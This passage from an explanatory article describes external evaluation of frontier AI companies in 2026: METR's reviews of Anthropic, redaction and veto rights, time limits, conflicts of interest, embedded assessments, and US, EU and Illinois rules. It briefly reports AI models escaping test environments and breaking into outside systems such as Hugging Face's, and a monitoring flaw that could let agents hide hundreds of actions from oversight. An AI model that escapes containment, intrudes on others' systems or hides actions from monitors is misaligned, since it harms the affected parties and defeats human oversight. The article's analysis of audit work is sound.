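In an earlier case, METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, for which Anthropic had surveyed how people inside the company used its models. METR found that Anthropic's summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a negative. It also criticized the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detailed answer options. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.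 A reader told only that METR agreed would have misjudged how good Anthropic's evidence was.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions. A veto still lets a company choose which reviews readers see. If a developer commissioned ten reviews, four of them critical, and blocked two of the critical ones, 25% of the published reviews would be critical instead of 40%.

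### Access and the right to publish

The terms of such work varied widely in 2026, even for the same evaluator. The table draws on METR's statements and on Reuters stories carried by NDTV (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*) and The Straits Times (*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

| Work | What the evaluators could see | What they could publish |
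|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | A full review, unless Anthropic vetoed or redacted it |
| METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic, November | Internal data, supplied over about 11 weeks, and staff interviews | A detailed report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had. |
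| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Findings without Anthropic's approval. The company can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. |
| SecureBio's review of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk chapter, under way in October | Information for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |

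Better access for auditors did not always give the public more evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had what it called unprecedented access to internal data for the November study. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

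METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's judgement of it. This is a serious limitation because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and members of METR's team disagreed about some points.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

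When auditors have the right to disclose redactions, a report without any can be more reassuring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies' redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR and Redwood could not offer the same assurance about their work at OpenAI. They found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

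Anthropic is now developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The second tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The third adds employee-like access. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first, though Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. SecureBio covers biology, one of the areas where an independent account would help most because readers depend heavily on hidden tests, but for now it needs approval to publish.

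### Time and money

Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what their reports must include. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has tried to fill this gap with AEF-1, a voluntary standard. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation and includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

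SecureBio's answers for OpenAI's Astra model show that auditors can get too little time. SecureBio agreed to five business days and narrowed its assessment to fit, but got only four. AEF-1 made the shortage public but did not prevent it.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said AI companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

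METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but the companies give it free access to their models. METR acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such overlaps are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers.

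Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic chose as an evaluator in September 2026, has a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, while nonprofits in Anthropic's planned pilots would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside a lab should have no other significant business with it.

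Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar condition, that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it may not depend on Anthropic in that sense, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner happy. Neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest.

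### Embedded assessments

The main proposal for deeper access is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with much the same access as its employees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

The first trial took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

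METR and Redwood later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

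Evaluators embedded in a company could search its training data for items from a hidden test and count its unpublished test runs. But the paper recommends starting with how well developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what restrictions they place on those agents, and whether their models are aligned.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that developers give evaluators any further information they ask for, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and explains it. They also consider how much evaluators should publish, from nothing to a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report.

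A summary protects trade secrets better, but readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement as well as their honesty. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months, with the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations that the developer has not acted on. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions.

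The paper also proposes that a senior employee be responsible for the company's response to a bad finding. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would publish a plan saying which recommendations it would adopt. In time, a government body would hear about serious problems the company had failed to fix.

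METR's new terms at Anthropic meet some of these recommendations because the company gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. But evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier still work under what amounts to a veto.

### Is access enough?

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, is about how to ensure that evaluators' access to AI companies produces useful results. The Hugging Face investigation supports the distinction between access and evidence, because the evaluators were inside OpenAI's offices but could not run the most obvious experiment, putting questions to the model.

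Preparing to give an outside reviewer access can also expose mistakes before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to review, it noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

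In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend less effort confirming them and more on producing new evidence.

Cotra argues that publishing the evidence would let competing companies copy methods that work and let outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress, reach their own conclusions. Her third argument is the most relevant to auditing. When evaluators explain their evidence and methods, other experts can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. But she accepts there are limits. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods in an appendix but did not include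 its prompts or code.

Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or competitors, and that deep access for a few evaluators is the best substitute. An auditor of a hidden test can at least publish how it sampled the items and how many were faulty.

### The rules in December 2026

Leading AI companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, NPR reported. On 3 December the White House said that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

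The accord lacks detailed standards for auditors' work, so a company might meet the deadline by hiring a firm that reviews its procedures but never looks at a test's answer key. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far chosen their own evaluators, and Tom's Guide notes that the companies keep considerable control over what the public sees.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant because it covers model testing. Companies that sign it must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.). The signatories are responsible for arranging these evaluations, so they have a large say in who conducts them. According to NPR, the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation but does not require it.

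The code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. This can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code does not define these terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose interpreting best practice as black-box access with minimal information about the model, the state of the art as grey-box access with substantial information, and the innovative level as white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and low-risk models, and the highest when a model's abilities have jumped or a release depends on the result. These are the researchers' interpretations, so a company could still argue that a few days of prompting was appropriate for a major new model.

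Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Each developer must "retain a third party", so it hires its own auditor, as the factories did under Gujarat's old system.

An auditor under SB 315 checks whether a developer complies with the law's requirements. One requirement is to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The public can then compare the framework with the company's conduct. But a developer could follow its framework and pass the audit even if a tenth of the answers in its private virology test's answer key were wrong.
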